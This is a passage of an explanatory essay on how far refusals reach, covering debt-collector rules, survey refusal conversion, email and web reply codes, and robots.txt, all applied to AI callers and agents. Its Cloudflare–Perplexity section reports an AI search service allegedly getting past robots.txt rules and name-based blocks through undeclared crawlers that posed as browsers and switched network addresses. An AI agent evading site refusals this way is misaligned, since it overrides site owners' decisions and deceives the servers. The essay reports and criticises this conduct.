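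There are three exceptions. After someone opts out of electronic messages, a collector may send one electronic confirmation, as long as it contains only an acknowledgement and a promise to comply. If the person contacts the collector through the medium she refused, the collector may respond once through it. The collector may also use a refused medium when another law requires it.

A person can also refuse contact at certain times or places. If she says that she can't talk on weekday afternoons, the collector must not contact her then. She need not use the word "inconvenient", and here too the commentary lets the collector ask what she meant. Without other information, a collector must assume that contact before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the consumer's local time is inconvenient. An email counts as sent when it leaves the collector, so one sent at 3 a.m. breaks the rule no matter when she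 reads it. A collector also must not contact her at work if it knows or has reason to know that her employer forbids such calls.

A consumer must write to a debt collector to end all contact about a debt. Once the collector receives written notice that she refuses to pay or wants it to stop communicating, it may contact her about that debt only to say that it is ending its collection efforts, or that it or the creditor may use, or intends to use, a particular remedy, such as a lawsuit. An email or a message through the collector's website counts as writing if the collector accepts messages that way.

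A debtor's request that a collector stop using the phone applies to the collection of any debt, so a collector that holds two of her debts can't call about the second. Written notice to cease communication covers every medium but only the debt in question, so a debtor who wants no contact about any of her debts has to mention each one in her letter.

Regulation F also limits calls to people who haven't refused them. A collector is presumed to violate the ban on harassing calls if it calls someone about a particular debt more than seven times in seven consecutive days, or calls again within seven days of speaking to them about it, counting the day of the conversation as the first. A collector that stays within both limits is presumed to comply.

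Either side can rebut these presumptions. A collector might justify an eighth call if it had urgent information that would let the consumer avoid some harm outside the collector's control. A consumer might show that six calls were harassment because they came within an hour, or because she had already said she didn't want to hear about the debt again. The commentary lists both the pattern of the calls and what the consumer said earlier as factors.

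Calls that reach a screener count towards the seven-call threshold. Under the commentary, a call has connected if the phone rings unanswered or if it goes to voicemail or another recorded message, even when the collector can't leave a message. A busy signal doesn't count. But talking only to a screener presumably isn't a conversation with the consumer, so it wouldn't start the seven-day wait.

Seven calls a week would be a poor guide for an assistant seeking a quote. The limit applies separately to each debt, so an agency could call a person with three debts 21 times in a week and still be presumed to comply. Congress and the Bureau were also writing rules for calls to people who owe money and may have good reason not to answer, whereas a roofer owes the homeowner nothing.

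### A debtor says "stop calling me" on Monday

Suppose a debt collector calls a woman about an unpaid medical bill, and she says "stop calling me." She has refused phone calls as a medium, so the collector must stop phoning her. She hasn't refused all contact, because she mentioned only calls and didn't put anything in writing.

| Medium | What the collector may do that week |
|---|---|
| Phone | Place no calls, but respond once if she rings first |
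| Text | Write between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., with instructions for opting out, unless she meant texts too |
| Email | Write between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., with instructions for opting out |
| Letter | Write to her |

The phone row would look similar for a few days even without her refusal. She and the collector spoke about the debt on Monday, so another call before the following Monday would presumably be too soon. Her refusal matters most after the seven-day wait ends, because it has no end date and the collector still may not call her.

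Texts are the hardest case because it is unclear whether "stop calling me" covers them. The commentary lists phone calls, texts, emails and letters as different means of communication, so read literally, she refused only calls. But a text arrives on the same phone, often from the same number, and many people would include it. If she had stayed on the line, the collector could have asked whether she meant texts too. Since she hung up, a careful collector would switch to a letter or an email, because neither depends on a disputed reading of her words. An AI caller in that position should do the same.

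If the collector does text her, it must explain a simple way to opt out of further texts to that number. A reply of "STOP" would end texts to that number, but the collector could still email her. If she writes from her own email account to say "stop contacting me about this bill", and the collector accepts email from consumers, it must stop contacting her about the bill through any channel, apart from the few notices the exceptions allow.

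Suppose she had instead said "stop contacting me" on the phone. That is broader than "stop calling me", but it isn't written notice, so it doesn't trigger the rule that ends all communication. Her words would still count in court as evidence that any further calls were harassment, so a collector would have a poor defense in arguing that she had named no particular medium either. The sensible response is to tell her that a written request will end all contact, explain where to send it, and hold off on contacting her in the meantime.

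The collector should also avoid using every channel she didn't mention. The commentary describes a collector that makes seven unanswered calls in a week, which is within the limit, and also sends multiple unsolicited emails about the debt. Together, the calls and emails may violate the general ban on harassment, even though the calls alone would not. If she has refused calls, Regulation F allows an email about the bill instead, but three emails, two texts and a letter within the week would give her a strong harassment case.

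If the collector uses an AI agent to call her, the FCC's rules apply as well. Under those rules, a collector that had designated a key press as its exclusive opt-out method might be free to ignore a spoken refusal. Regulation F does not permit this, so her request that the collector not contact her by phone is enough to require it to stop calling.

### "For the time being"

British law describes the reach of a refusal more briefly. Regulation 21 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR) forbids unsolicited marketing calls to a subscriber who has told the caller that such calls "should not for the time being be made on that line". It mainly covers calls made by people. A separate regulation requires prior consent for marketing calls from automated systems that transmit sounds other than live speech, which seems to include AI voices.

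The objection in regulation 21 covers one caller, one kind of call and one line. Under this wording, a roofer who objects to marketing calls on his mobile has not objected to them on his office line. Nor does his objection cover a customer's assistant asking for a quote, because that call isn't marketing. The more natural reading of "for the time being" is that the objection lasts until the subscriber withdraws it, rather than lapsing after a while, because the phrase sets no period after which the caller may try again.

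The regulation uses the same phrase for permission. A person whose number is on the national do-not-call registry for marketing calls may tell a particular company that he does not, for the time being, object to its calls. He can withdraw that permission at any time, and the company must then stop calling that number.

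## Calling back after a refusal in survey research

Survey researchers have used refusal conversion for decades and counted the results. It means going back to someone who declined an interview and trying to persuade them to take part.

Survey researchers have a better reason than most callers to call back after a refusal. A salesperson who hears "no" can try the next name on the list, but a pollster who picks people at random needs those particular people. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) explains in its *Standard Definitions* (2023) that swapping one person for another violates random sampling. People who refuse may also hold different views from people who agree, which would skew the results.

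Refusals have also become more common. According to *Current Knowledge and Considerations Regarding Survey Refusals*, a 2014 report for AAPOR by Dutwin, Loft and colleagues, surveys in the 1990s often had one refusal for every one or two completed interviews, but by 2014 three or more refusals per completed interview were common.

### Soft and hard refusals

"I'm feeding the baby right now" is a soft refusal, because the reason will pass. A person who says "do not call me again", asks to come off the list or threatens legal action has given a hard refusal, and Dutwin and colleagues say that researchers should never contact that person again. ACSPRI, an Australian research consortium, has calling software that gives interviewers "I don't feel like doing this questionnaire" as an example of a soft refusal and "I do not wish to do this questionnaire, do not call again" as an example of a hard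 one.

Survey organisations draw their own line between these extremes, and anger is a difficult case. Dutwin and colleagues suggest at one point that it may be wrong to treat every angry refusal as hard, because one study found that calmer people were no easier to convert. Later they call it straightforward to treat angry or hostile people as hard refusals. Only the second view helps a caller judge how far a refusal reaches, because it concerns whether the person should get another call rather than whether that call would work.

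In telephone surveys, often more than half of recorded refusals come from people who say "hello" and then hang up without another word. They may have expected a sales pitch, and the interviewer may not know whether they were the person the survey was meant to reach. The case for calling again is strongest for these people, because they turned down the call without learning what it was about.

### How researchers ask again

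Researchers usually wait before calling back someone who has refused. Dutwin and colleagues describe nine national telephone surveys that the University of Maryland ran between 1995 and 2000. Second requests did worst in the first six days after a refusal, did better from the seventh day to about the eighteenth, and then became less successful again. But researchers waited less than a week mainly when a survey was about to end, so something else about the last days of a survey may explain the poor early results. In a Californian health survey, researchers randomly assigned people who had refused to a wait of one, two or three weeks, and the length of the wait made almost no difference.

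A week therefore seems long enough, and an hour is probably far too short. But these studies measured when people were most likely to say yes, not how long they wanted to be left alone.

A different interviewer usually makes the second request. Calderwood, Plewis and colleagues note that survey organisations often choose a more experienced one. Dutwin and colleagues cite Gwartney's 2007 advice that interviewers review the record of earlier contacts before trying again. They also report a study in which listening to a recording of the refusal didn't help and may have made a second refusal more likely.

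Researchers may also send a letter or switch channels. In one survey, a letter to households recorded as "final" refusals raised the response rate by about two percentage points, and by more if it came with money. The Swiss Household Panel, which starts by phone, offers people who refuse an interview in person or online. In some American states, researchers on a large government health survey write to people who refused by phone unless the refusal was hard, so they treat only a hard refusal as applying to every channel.

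Dutwin and colleagues advise against a third request if the second also fails. The second request can take more than one call, since an unanswered call doesn't give anyone a chance to refuse again. In the Maryland surveys, converting a refusal took almost five calls on average.

### Whether someone else's refusal counts

Suppose a survey has picked a woman at random from her household, and her husband answers the phone and says they aren't interested. AAPOR gives his refusal a different code from the one it would give hers.

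| What happened | AAPOR code in a random phone survey | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen person refuses | 2.112 | Refusal |
| Someone else refuses for the household | 2.111 | Refusal |
| The chosen person misses an agreed appointment | 2.1132 | Implicit refusal |
| The chosen person replies "STOP" to a survey text | 2.1133 | Implicit refusal |
| Voicemail confirms that the number is the right one | 2.22 | Non-contact |
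| Call screening or blocking stops the call | 3.124 | Unknown whether anyone eligible is there |

The codes beginning with 2 are for people or households known to qualify for the survey. Once a case has a refusal on record, it stays a refusal even if nobody answers the next ten calls. It changes only if someone later gives an interview or the researchers learn that the household doesn't qualify.

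The husband's "no" therefore counts as a refusal in the statistics, but it is a weaker reason not to call again. Some researchers call back even after an adamant refusal if they don't know whether it came from the chosen person. This seems right for a survey, because the woman should decide for herself whether to share her opinions. But if her husband says "never call us again", the survey organisation has to stop calling a shared phone, since it can't stop calling him and still call her.

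Calling back to reach the person chosen for the survey is different from calling back to find someone easier to persuade. In *Refusal Conversions are Different*, Wagner (2010) passes on his colleagues' suggestion to try another time of day, in case someone "more cooperative" answers. That is sensible if the survey needs a particular person and she works mornings. If anyone in the household would do, it is more like redialling an insurer in the hope of reaching a less careful employee.

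A security guard who turns an interviewer away from a block of flats doesn't represent the people inside, so AAPOR doesn't count this as a refusal. AAPOR records a refusal if the guard passes on the request and reports that a resident said no.

Businesses are different because a receptionist does work for the firm. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025) counts a gatekeeper's "no" as a refusal by the establishment and has a separate code for a refusal by the person who has the data. A roofing firm's AI receptionist that hears a request and declines it fits the gatekeeper code best. The homeowner's assistant has less reason than a pollster to try to get past the receptionist, because a pollster needs one particular person's answers. The assistant wants a quote from the firm, and the firm's owner can let a receptionist refuse that.

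The same guide has temporary codes for "told to call back" and "other mode requested", so an interviewer can record that someone refused only for now, or only on one channel, without marking the whole survey as refused. AAPOR also tells researchers to keep the full history of a case rather than overwrite it. An AI caller that starts every call with no memory needs that history even more than a human interviewer does.

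### What a second request achieves

Dutwin and colleagues put the usual success rate for calling back after a refusal in landline surveys at 10% to 30% of attempts. The share of all first refusers who later took part would be lower, because researchers don't call back people who refused firmly. If 1,000 people refuse, 300 of them firmly, and 20% of the other 700 agree when asked again, 14% of all refusers have taken part. Some of the successes may also be households that answered a few screening questions and turned out not to qualify.

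Interviewing people who first refused can cost less than interviewing others. In a large national survey that dialled random numbers, an ordinary interview cost about three times as much, because many random numbers are disconnected or belong to businesses, while a number where somebody has refused very likely reaches a household. This 2007 study is the only one on cost that Dutwin and colleagues knew of, and it doesn't count the time of people who refused twice.

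Converted refusers usually have little effect on a survey's overall results, partly because they are few. If half of the 900 people who agreed at once trust the government, and only 40% of 100 converted refusers do, adding the second group moves the result from 50% to 49%. The change could be larger within a small subgroup, but few of the studies examined such subgroups.

The Survey of Consumer Attitudes, an American telephone survey, kept its response rate at roughly 70% from 1979 to 1996, but the share of interviews that required persuading someone who had first refused doubled. Leaving these people out would have lowered the response rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. They differed from other respondents on the survey's index of consumer confidence, but the difference disappeared after researchers adjusted for demographic characteristics.

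Keeter and colleagues (2000), in *Consequences of Reducing Nonresponse in a National Telephone Survey*, tested persistence more broadly by putting the same questions to two national samples. In one survey, they spent five days interviewing adults who were at home when the phone rang, and the response rate was 36.0%. In the other, they spent eight weeks and chose at random among all the adults in each household, and the response rate was 60.6%. The two surveys produced similar results across 91 comparisons.

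This weakens the case for persistence, though it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal conversion, because the surveys also differed in length and in how they chose people. Both missed the nearly 40% who didn't respond even to the longer survey. If those people had unusual views, neither survey would have shown it.

The conversion rates show that many first refusals concern the moment, the approach or the person who picked up rather than the survey itself, but not that people welcomed the second request. At a success rate of 10% to 30%, researchers bother between two and nine households in vain for each one they convert. Some of those who agree may just be giving in. Converted refusers tend to skip more questions, although the three studies that could check their answers against records found those answers no less accurate.

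### The ethical objection and the profession's reply

Taking part in most surveys is voluntary, and a choice isn't fully voluntary if "no" only leads to another request. A refusal can also be a request for privacy, which a caller ignores by calling again.

*Refusal conversion* (Voorpostel, 2019) reports a reply by Stoop and colleagues, who argue that people who refused at first generally don't feel harassed by a second request, and that many of them then cooperate. That many cooperate isn't evidence about those who refused again. The claim about harassment is more relevant but harder to establish, because the people who most resent a second call are probably the least willing to answer questions about it.

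A better defence, from Dutwin and colleagues, is that people should know what they are refusing. Someone who hung up after "hello" hasn't made an informed choice, and a second call gives them a chance to make one. This defence also limits the practice. If the person selected for the survey has heard what it is about and still says no, they don't advocate trying to change that person's mind. In unclear cases, they would rather lose an interview than upset someone.

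By the same test, an AI caller has less reason to call back a roofer who read its request and declined than a roofer whose call screener garbled the request.

In the United States, institutional review boards, the ethics committees that oversee research on people, may set stricter limits. Some restrict how often researchers may try to reach a person, and a board member may object to any second request after a refusal. When Dutwin and colleagues wrote, boards had no standard for how many attempts counted as harassment. Federal rules exempt much survey research from review, though some boards review it anyway. Dutwin and colleagues want researchers to explain to boards why they ask again, but accept that boards may have good reason to be uneasy about paying reluctant people more than willing ones for the same interview.

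Survey firms also need to define how far a hard refusal reaches. Dutwin and colleagues want every firm to keep its own do-not-call list, and they think someone who asks to go on it probably expects calls to stop for all the firm's studies, not just the current one. They would also add people to the list who asked in person, by letter or by email, although keeping one list for every channel may conflict with promises of confidentiality. They leave open whether the firm's clients should also have to honor the request, and how long it should last. As many as 15% of landline numbers may change hands each year, and at that rate more than half the numbers on a list would belong to someone else after five years.

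### Polls and call screeners

When Apple announced its iPhone call screener in 2025, pollsters worried that it would stop their calls along with the spam. Hot Air's *Should We Care If Apple's New iOS26 Kills Political Polling* (2025) quotes the pollster Patrick Ruffini, who asked Apple to treat genuine research differently from telemarketing, as the national do-not-call rules do. The blogger replied that polls had themselves become a constant stream of unwanted calls.

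The blogger has the better argument. The do-not-call exemption lets pollsters ring people, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer. Apple would also need a way to recognise genuine research, and a salesperson can claim to be conducting a survey. Gallup has a fairer complaint about older call-blocking apps, which generally don't distinguish polls from sales calls, whereas the iPhone's screener lets a pollster explain the call.

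Campaigns and Elections' *iOS 26 is Out Next Week. Here’s What Campaigners Should Know* predicted serious effects on contact with voters, while Voxco's *iOS 26 Call Screening* predicted little change, because the feature is optional and fewer than 4% of Android users had adopted a similar one. Voxco had a commercial reason to reassure researchers who use phone surveys, and we can't infer from the low Android figure how many iPhone owners would turn screening on.

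Some pollsters considered moving to methods such as online polls that people choose to join. NOTUS's *Apple’s New iOS Update Could Further Damage an Already Struggling Polling Industry* points out that pollsters would then no longer know each person's chance of being in the sample. These methods avoid the call screener without bothering anyone who refused, but they give up the random sampling that justified calling people back.

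Screeners also make it harder to tell from survey records who refused. AAPOR's code for call screening in a random phone survey leaves open whether the number belongs to a household. In its guide for business surveys, where researchers usually know that the firm exists, call screening counts as a non-contact. Neither code is for refusals, so a person who reads the pollster's explanation and declines may not be counted as a refusal.

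Suppose a survey dials 1,000 numbers and 300 people refuse. Then 100 of those 300 turn on screening and decline the same call without speaking to the interviewer.

| | Before screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded refusals | 300 | 200 |
| Other eligible cases without an interview | 200 | 200 |
| Eligibility unknown | 400 | 500 |
| Refusals as a share of all numbers | 30% | 20% |
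| Refusals as a share of numbers known to be eligible | 50% | 40% |

Both refusal rates have fallen by ten points, although the same people have refused. People who declined through a screener may also get more calls than those who refused aloud. Dutwin and colleagues describe this effect with silent hang-ups. Some organisations log these as ordinary callbacks, so they may call those numbers many more times than if they had recorded a refusal.

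AI could make this worse, because human interviewers' time limits how often a survey can ask again. Some organisations log hang-ups as callbacks partly because they have too few trained refusal converters to handle so many refusals, but an AI interviewer could redial everyone who refused. AAPOR (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use AI tools for interviewing, among other tasks.

Using AI interviewers would also complicate the custom of sending a different interviewer after a refusal. A second copy of the same model with a new voice is not really a different interviewer, so the limit of one more request should apply to the survey organisation as a whole, however many voices it uses. If someone hung up because the interviewer was software, a single call from a person would be easier to justify, since it removes what they objected to.

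## Refusals by web and mail servers

Survey interviewers have to judge from a few words whether a refusal is soft or hard. Mail servers use separate codes for the two, and an assistant that emails the roofer after a failed call may well receive one. Web servers also use codes, but these depend more on who sent the request.

### Temporary and permanent refusals by email

In *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing email between servers, the first digit of a reply shows whether a refusal is temporary or permanent. The sender should try again after a 4, but after a 5 it "SHOULD NOT repeat the exact request (in the same sequence)". As a rule of thumb, a server should send a 4 if the same message could succeed later "without any change in command form or in properties of the sender or receiver".

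Under the standard, the sender should resend the identical email after a reply code beginning with 4. Klensin recommends waiting at least 30 minutes between attempts and not giving up for four or five days.

After a reply code starting with 5, something has to change before the sender tries again. Klensin's examples are a corrected spelling and a changed account status, and he expects a person to decide when to retry. If the server permanently refuses a message after receiving all of it, the sender shouldn't try that server again until a user has reviewed the problem or somebody has intervened in another way. It is safer for an assistant to show the user the refusal, even if its own judgement could arguably count as an intervention.

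Read literally, "the exact request" is a lenient rule, since adding a comma makes the request a different one. Suppose the roofer's server rejects the assistant's email because the attached photos are too large. Sending smaller photos addresses the reason for the refusal, so the new email is a meaningfully different request. If the server rejects the email as spam, rewording it until it gets through is as unfair as rewording a message until it gets past a call screener.

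*SMTP 521 and 556 Reply Codes* (Klensin, 2015) reserves these two codes for hosts that accept no mail at all, not for hosts that accept some messages and reject others. The refusal therefore covers every sender but only the email channel, so it gives the assistant no reason to avoid the phone.

### Greylisting

Some mail servers refuse an unknown sender's first attempt to see whether the sender tries again. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) defines this practice as giving unknown senders temporarily worse service to prevent abuse. Typically, the server records the sending machine's network address and the sender's and recipient's email addresses, then replies with a 4xx code, which signals a temporary failure. If the same combination returns after a set delay, the server accepts the message. Ordinary mail software queues a refused message and tries again, while a lot of spam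 software sends each message only once.

A legitimate sender therefore passes the test by retrying. An assistant that treated the first refusal as final would fail. It might also fail if it retried after only ten seconds, or if it retried from a different network address, because the server would treat that address as a new sender and restart the delay.

A mail server's reply code beginning with 4 has a published meaning, which is that the sender should retry. A receptionist's "We can't help with that" doesn't include a request to retry, so it should not be treated as a test of this kind.

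### What 401, 403 and 429 ask of the client

A web status code that starts with 4 means that something is wrong with the request, whereas in email it means that the problem is temporary. An AI agent that has learned the email codes could easily misread a web refusal as temporary.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the main web standard, defines 401 (Unauthorized) as the reply to a request that lacks valid credentials, such as a password. The server must indicate what kind of credentials it accepts. If the client has already tried to log in and gets the same reply, it should show the response to its user instead of trying again.

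A 403 (Forbidden) means the server understood the request but refuses to carry it out. The client "SHOULD NOT automatically repeat the request with the same credentials", but it may repeat it with new or different ones. The new request might also fail, because the server might have refused for a reason unrelated to credentials.

The word "automatically" was a late addition. Reschke (2013) forwarded the proposal to the engineers revising the standard and explained that a client sometimes has to change something elsewhere after a 403 and then resubmit the request. For example, the user might accept new terms on another page or ask an administrator for access. Repeating the request with the same login is then reasonable, because the conditions for granting it have changed. An AI agent that only decides to try again has changed nothing, so its retry is still automatic in the relevant sense, even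 if the agent deliberated first.

The 429 code (Too Many Requests) is a time-limited refusal. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) allows the server to add a Retry-After header that gives the waiting time. Its example is a site that allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and asks for a wait of 3,600 seconds. But the standard doesn't define how a server identifies the user or counts requests. The server may count them page by page or across the whole site, so the refusal may also cover other pages. If the server counts by network address, the assistant may also have to wait because its company has been fetching pages for other customers from that address.

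| Reply | What the client should do | What makes the next attempt different |
|---|---|---|
| Web 401 | Supply valid credentials | Credentials that the server hasn't rejected |
| Web 403 | Not repeat the request automatically with the same credentials | Different credentials, or permission obtained elsewhere |
| Web 429 | Wait, for the stated time if there is one | The passage of time |
| Mail 4yz | Try again later | Nothing needs to change |
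| Mail 5yz | Not repeat the exact request | A corrected address, message or account |
| Mail 521 or 556 | Stop emailing that host | No change to the email will help |

None of the web codes shows whether a refusal covers AI systems in general. If the assistant tries to open the roofer's price list and gets a 403, the roofer may have closed that page to everyone, or his hosting company may block all automated visitors without his knowledge. The assistant may not even learn that it was refused. MDN's *403 Forbidden* explains that a site can send a 404 (Not Found) instead to avoid confirming that a page exists.

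After an unexplained 403, the assistant can give the homeowner the link so she can try it herself. It can also send the firm one email asking for a quote, since being refused a web page doesn't mean the firm won't discuss a job.

### Refusing crawlers in advance with robots.txt

A site can also publish a file called robots.txt to refuse automated visitors before they request a page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set out the format in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022). The file contains groups of rules listing which parts of the site crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) may or may not visit. Each group applies either to the crawlers it names or, if marked with an asterisk, to every crawler that no other group names.

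A site owner can thus refuse one crawler everything and refuse all the others only a single folder. That is more precise than most phone refusals, but the format has some traps:

- A crawler with its own group ignores the general one. If the roofer bars everyone from his quotes folder and then adds a group that bars one crawler from his photos, that crawler may now visit the quotes.
- "Every crawler" is the only class available. The format has no entry for AI systems, so a site that wants to refuse only those has to list them by name.
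- If the server answers a request for robots.txt itself with a 403, the crawler may treat the site as having no rules. A server error, by contrast, obliges the crawler to assume that the whole site is off limits.

Under the standard, crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, but the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler can read the file and still ignore the rules unless the server blocks it.

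### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI search engine that answers users' questions from web pages. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells tools for blocking bots, accused Perplexity of getting around both robots.txt rules and blocks on its crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Cloudflare, 2025) begins with complaints from customers that Perplexity could still get at their content after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

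Cloudflare then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and the public had no way to discover. It put up robots.txt files that barred all automated visitors, added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers described the sites' content in detail.

According to Cloudflare, after Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, further requests arrived that looked like they came from an ordinary person's browser and used network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, and the declared crawler's traffic at 20 to 25 million. If both estimates are right, 11% to 23% of the total was undeclared.

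Perplexity disputed the numbers. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, the company said Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or wrongly attributed Browserbase's traffic to Perplexity. Browserbase runs web browsers for other companies' software. Perplexity said it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower figure.

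The dispute over volume is hard to settle because Cloudflare says only that it recognised the undeclared crawler through machine learning and network signals. Cloudflare also had something to gain, since its report explains how its products block such traffic. But the evidence from the test sites doesn't depend on the volume estimate. Nobody else had a reason to visit those sites, so their content could hardly have reached Perplexity's answers unless something fetched it on Perplexity's behalf. If Browserbase fetched it, the refusal covered Browserbase too, just as Fidelis Care's refusal covers a doctor's office that switches to another AI vendor.

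Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. The crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page, the crawler stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under another name. An assistant can evidently obey such refusals and still be popular, though its users don't get the blocked pages.

When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests too, Perplexity gave vaguer answers drawn from other sources, including other websites. That seems fair if those sites had published the information themselves. But fetching a copy of the refused page from a company that had scraped it would be a channel switch, because the same request would go to a less careful supplier.

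### Whether robots.txt covers a single visit for a user

Perplexity's other defence, which doesn't depend on the numbers, was that users drove its traffic, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* says the company didn't deny the central accusation but argued that an assistant fetching a page for a person, at that moment, isn't a crawler. Fast Company Middle East sums up Perplexity's position as a belief that its agents should be able to access anything their users could.

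The standard's wording gives some support to both sides. It says that "crawlers are automated clients", and an AI agent is an automated client. But it justifies the rules by saying that site owners may find it inconvenient if crawlers visit every address on a site, and its example is a search engine following link after link. An assistant that opens one page for a homeowner does not move through the site in this way.

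How much this matters depends on whom the rule names. A general rule that a roofer's web designer copied into robots.txt in 2012 is weak evidence of what the roofer thinks about AI assistants, though an assistant loses little by obeying it, because it can still give the user the link. A rule against Perplexity-User is stronger evidence, because Perplexity uses that name for visits its users prompt. Other companies publish similar names. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that Anthropic lists Claude-User among the three crawlers that a site can control. A company that gives these visits their own name can't reasonably claim that a rule against that name was meant for something else.

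The argument about robots.txt hardly matters in Cloudflare's test, because the sites also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers outright. A server that blocks a program by name has refused its request, whether or not the program is a crawler.

The sites hadn't refused the user, who could have opened the pages in her own browser, but her access didn't give her assistant permission to open them. Similarly, an insurer that is willing to talk to a doctor's staff hasn't agreed to talk to an AI caller that poses as an employee. Amazon has since gone to court over a similar question about Perplexity's shopping agent.

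### Whether a new identity makes a new caller

The 403 rule lets a client come back with different credentials, but that does not excuse a crawler that returns under a different name. Credentials, such as a password or a key, give the server evidence of permission, while the name a program sends with its requests only describes the program. A crawler that drops its name gives the server less information than before and no new reason to grant the request.

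Perplexity could point out that web software has long identified itself by other programs' names. Fielding discourages the practice but tolerates it, noting that a server can treat a borrowed name as a sign that the user wants pages suited to that program. But that passage is about displaying pages properly, and a server that has just blocked a program by name isn't adapting pages for it.

Suppose instead that a trade directory returns a 403 to the assistant, and the homeowner has a paid account there. If the directory's terms let software use her account, logging in makes a new request, because it now comes from an identified subscriber. If the assistant uses up the account's hourly limit and gets a 429, opening a second account evades that limit, even though the code's definition doesn't mention accounts. The second account looks like a new customer, but the same person is still requesting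 more than the limit allows.

A change of network address is harder to interpret. Large companies send requests from many addresses for ordinary technical reasons, and an assistant that restarts on another machine may get a new address automatically. The timing of the change is more informative. Cloudflare says the undeclared crawler changed addresses in response to the block, which is hard to explain as maintenance.

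In *Billions of agents, one internet*, Browserbase argues that agents need to identify themselves but will do so only if sites don't indiscriminately punish them for it. Browserbase sells browsers to companies that run agents, so it benefits if sites let more agents in, but it is right about the incentive. Sites reward disguise when they block every agent that gives its name and admit every agent that looks like a person. Honest agents can fairly complain about this, and it is a reason for sites to refuse more selectively, but it doesn't entitle an agent to ignore a refusal it has already received.

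### Signed names

A site can refuse selectively only if it can trust the names that agents give. The IETF working group charter *Web Bot Auth* aims to let automated visitors prove cryptographically which company or product they belong to, and it explicitly includes AI agents acting for users. The agent's operator signs requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which the website uses to check the signatures. An impostor who copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

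The Web Bot Auth standard is behind schedule. The group writing it planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth signs the sender* describes the signing scheme as an individual proposal from June that the group hadn't yet adopted. Some companies already use the scheme. Cloudflare said in 2025 that ChatGPT's agent signed its requests, and Google began a trial with some of its own agents' requests in 2026. However, Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still advises sites to rely mainly on older checks.

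Signatures would let a website block only one AI vendor, as a stable phone number lets an insurer do. They wouldn't have stopped what Cloudflare described, because a crawler can omit its signature and imitate a browser. The charter excludes work on detecting bots that don't take part. It also excludes identifying the end user, so a site could refuse an assistant's company but not just one of its troublesome customers.

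Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots and enforce rate limits without tying a request to a particular sender. This suits a site that only wants to limit traffic, and it protects users' privacy. It seems less useful to a site owner who wants to refuse one company.

### Stated preferences

Another IETF group, AI Preferences (AIPREF), is working on how sites can state preferences about the use of their content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) divides uses into AI training, AI use and search. A site may allow or disallow each, or leave it unstated. According to the September draft, its contents don't reflect a consensus of the group, and recipients are free to decide whether to follow a preference.

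The "AI use" category comes closest to describing what the homeowner's assistant does. It covers giving content to a generative AI model when the user hasn't directly provided that content. It applies if the homeowner asks what the roofer charges and the assistant finds his price list, but not if she copies the list into a chat. The engineers writing the draft are still deciding whether pasting in a link counts as providing the content directly. The same question is unresolved in the Perplexity dispute.

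AI companies have moved ahead with a shared opt-out that covers only training. On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft for a robots.txt entry that sites can use to tell every participating company whether it may train on their content. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reported in November that Anthropic had started to implement it, that OpenAI planned to do so in the coming months, and that Microsoft and Google would follow in 2027. The IETF hasn't endorsed the draft, which expires in May 2027 unless renewed. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, a publishers' representative complained that the companies were forcing through a standard that falls far short of what content owners need.

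The entry covers what companies do with content, not whether their crawlers may fetch it, and a general rule against all crawlers doesn't count as a refusal of training. Even this narrow refusal will reach further at Google than at Microsoft. According to Search Engine Journal, Google plans to also keep the site's content out of some Gemini answers, unless the site has set Google's own control separately. Microsoft will have a separate setting for AI answers, so a site can refuse training by Microsoft and still appear in its AI answers.

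A site can use these tools to specify which crawlers it refuses, which pages are off limits and, soon, which uses it objects to. It can't use them to say "not this month", "email us instead" or "your user is welcome to look for herself". A 403 response has been able to include all of these for years, because the standard lets a server explain its reason in the text sent with the code. Older crawlers had no use for a plain-English explanation, but an AI agent can read one. A roofer who wants work but not automated visits could therefore have his site return a 403 with a sentence saying so and an address for quotes.

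## Amazon v. Perplexity: a refusal addressed to a shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns an agent that works inside customers' Amazon accounts with their permission, whereas the sites in Cloudflare's test of Perplexity's crawlers required no login. Amazon wants those customers in its store, but it has told Perplexity several times to keep the agent out.

The agent comes with Comet, Perplexity's web browser. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Comet runs on the user's own machine, as Google Chrome does, and the agent, called the Assistant, is optional. If a customer asks it to reorder coffee filters, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for navigating the site, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Only her browser exchanges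 data with Amazon's servers, which later decided an appeal.

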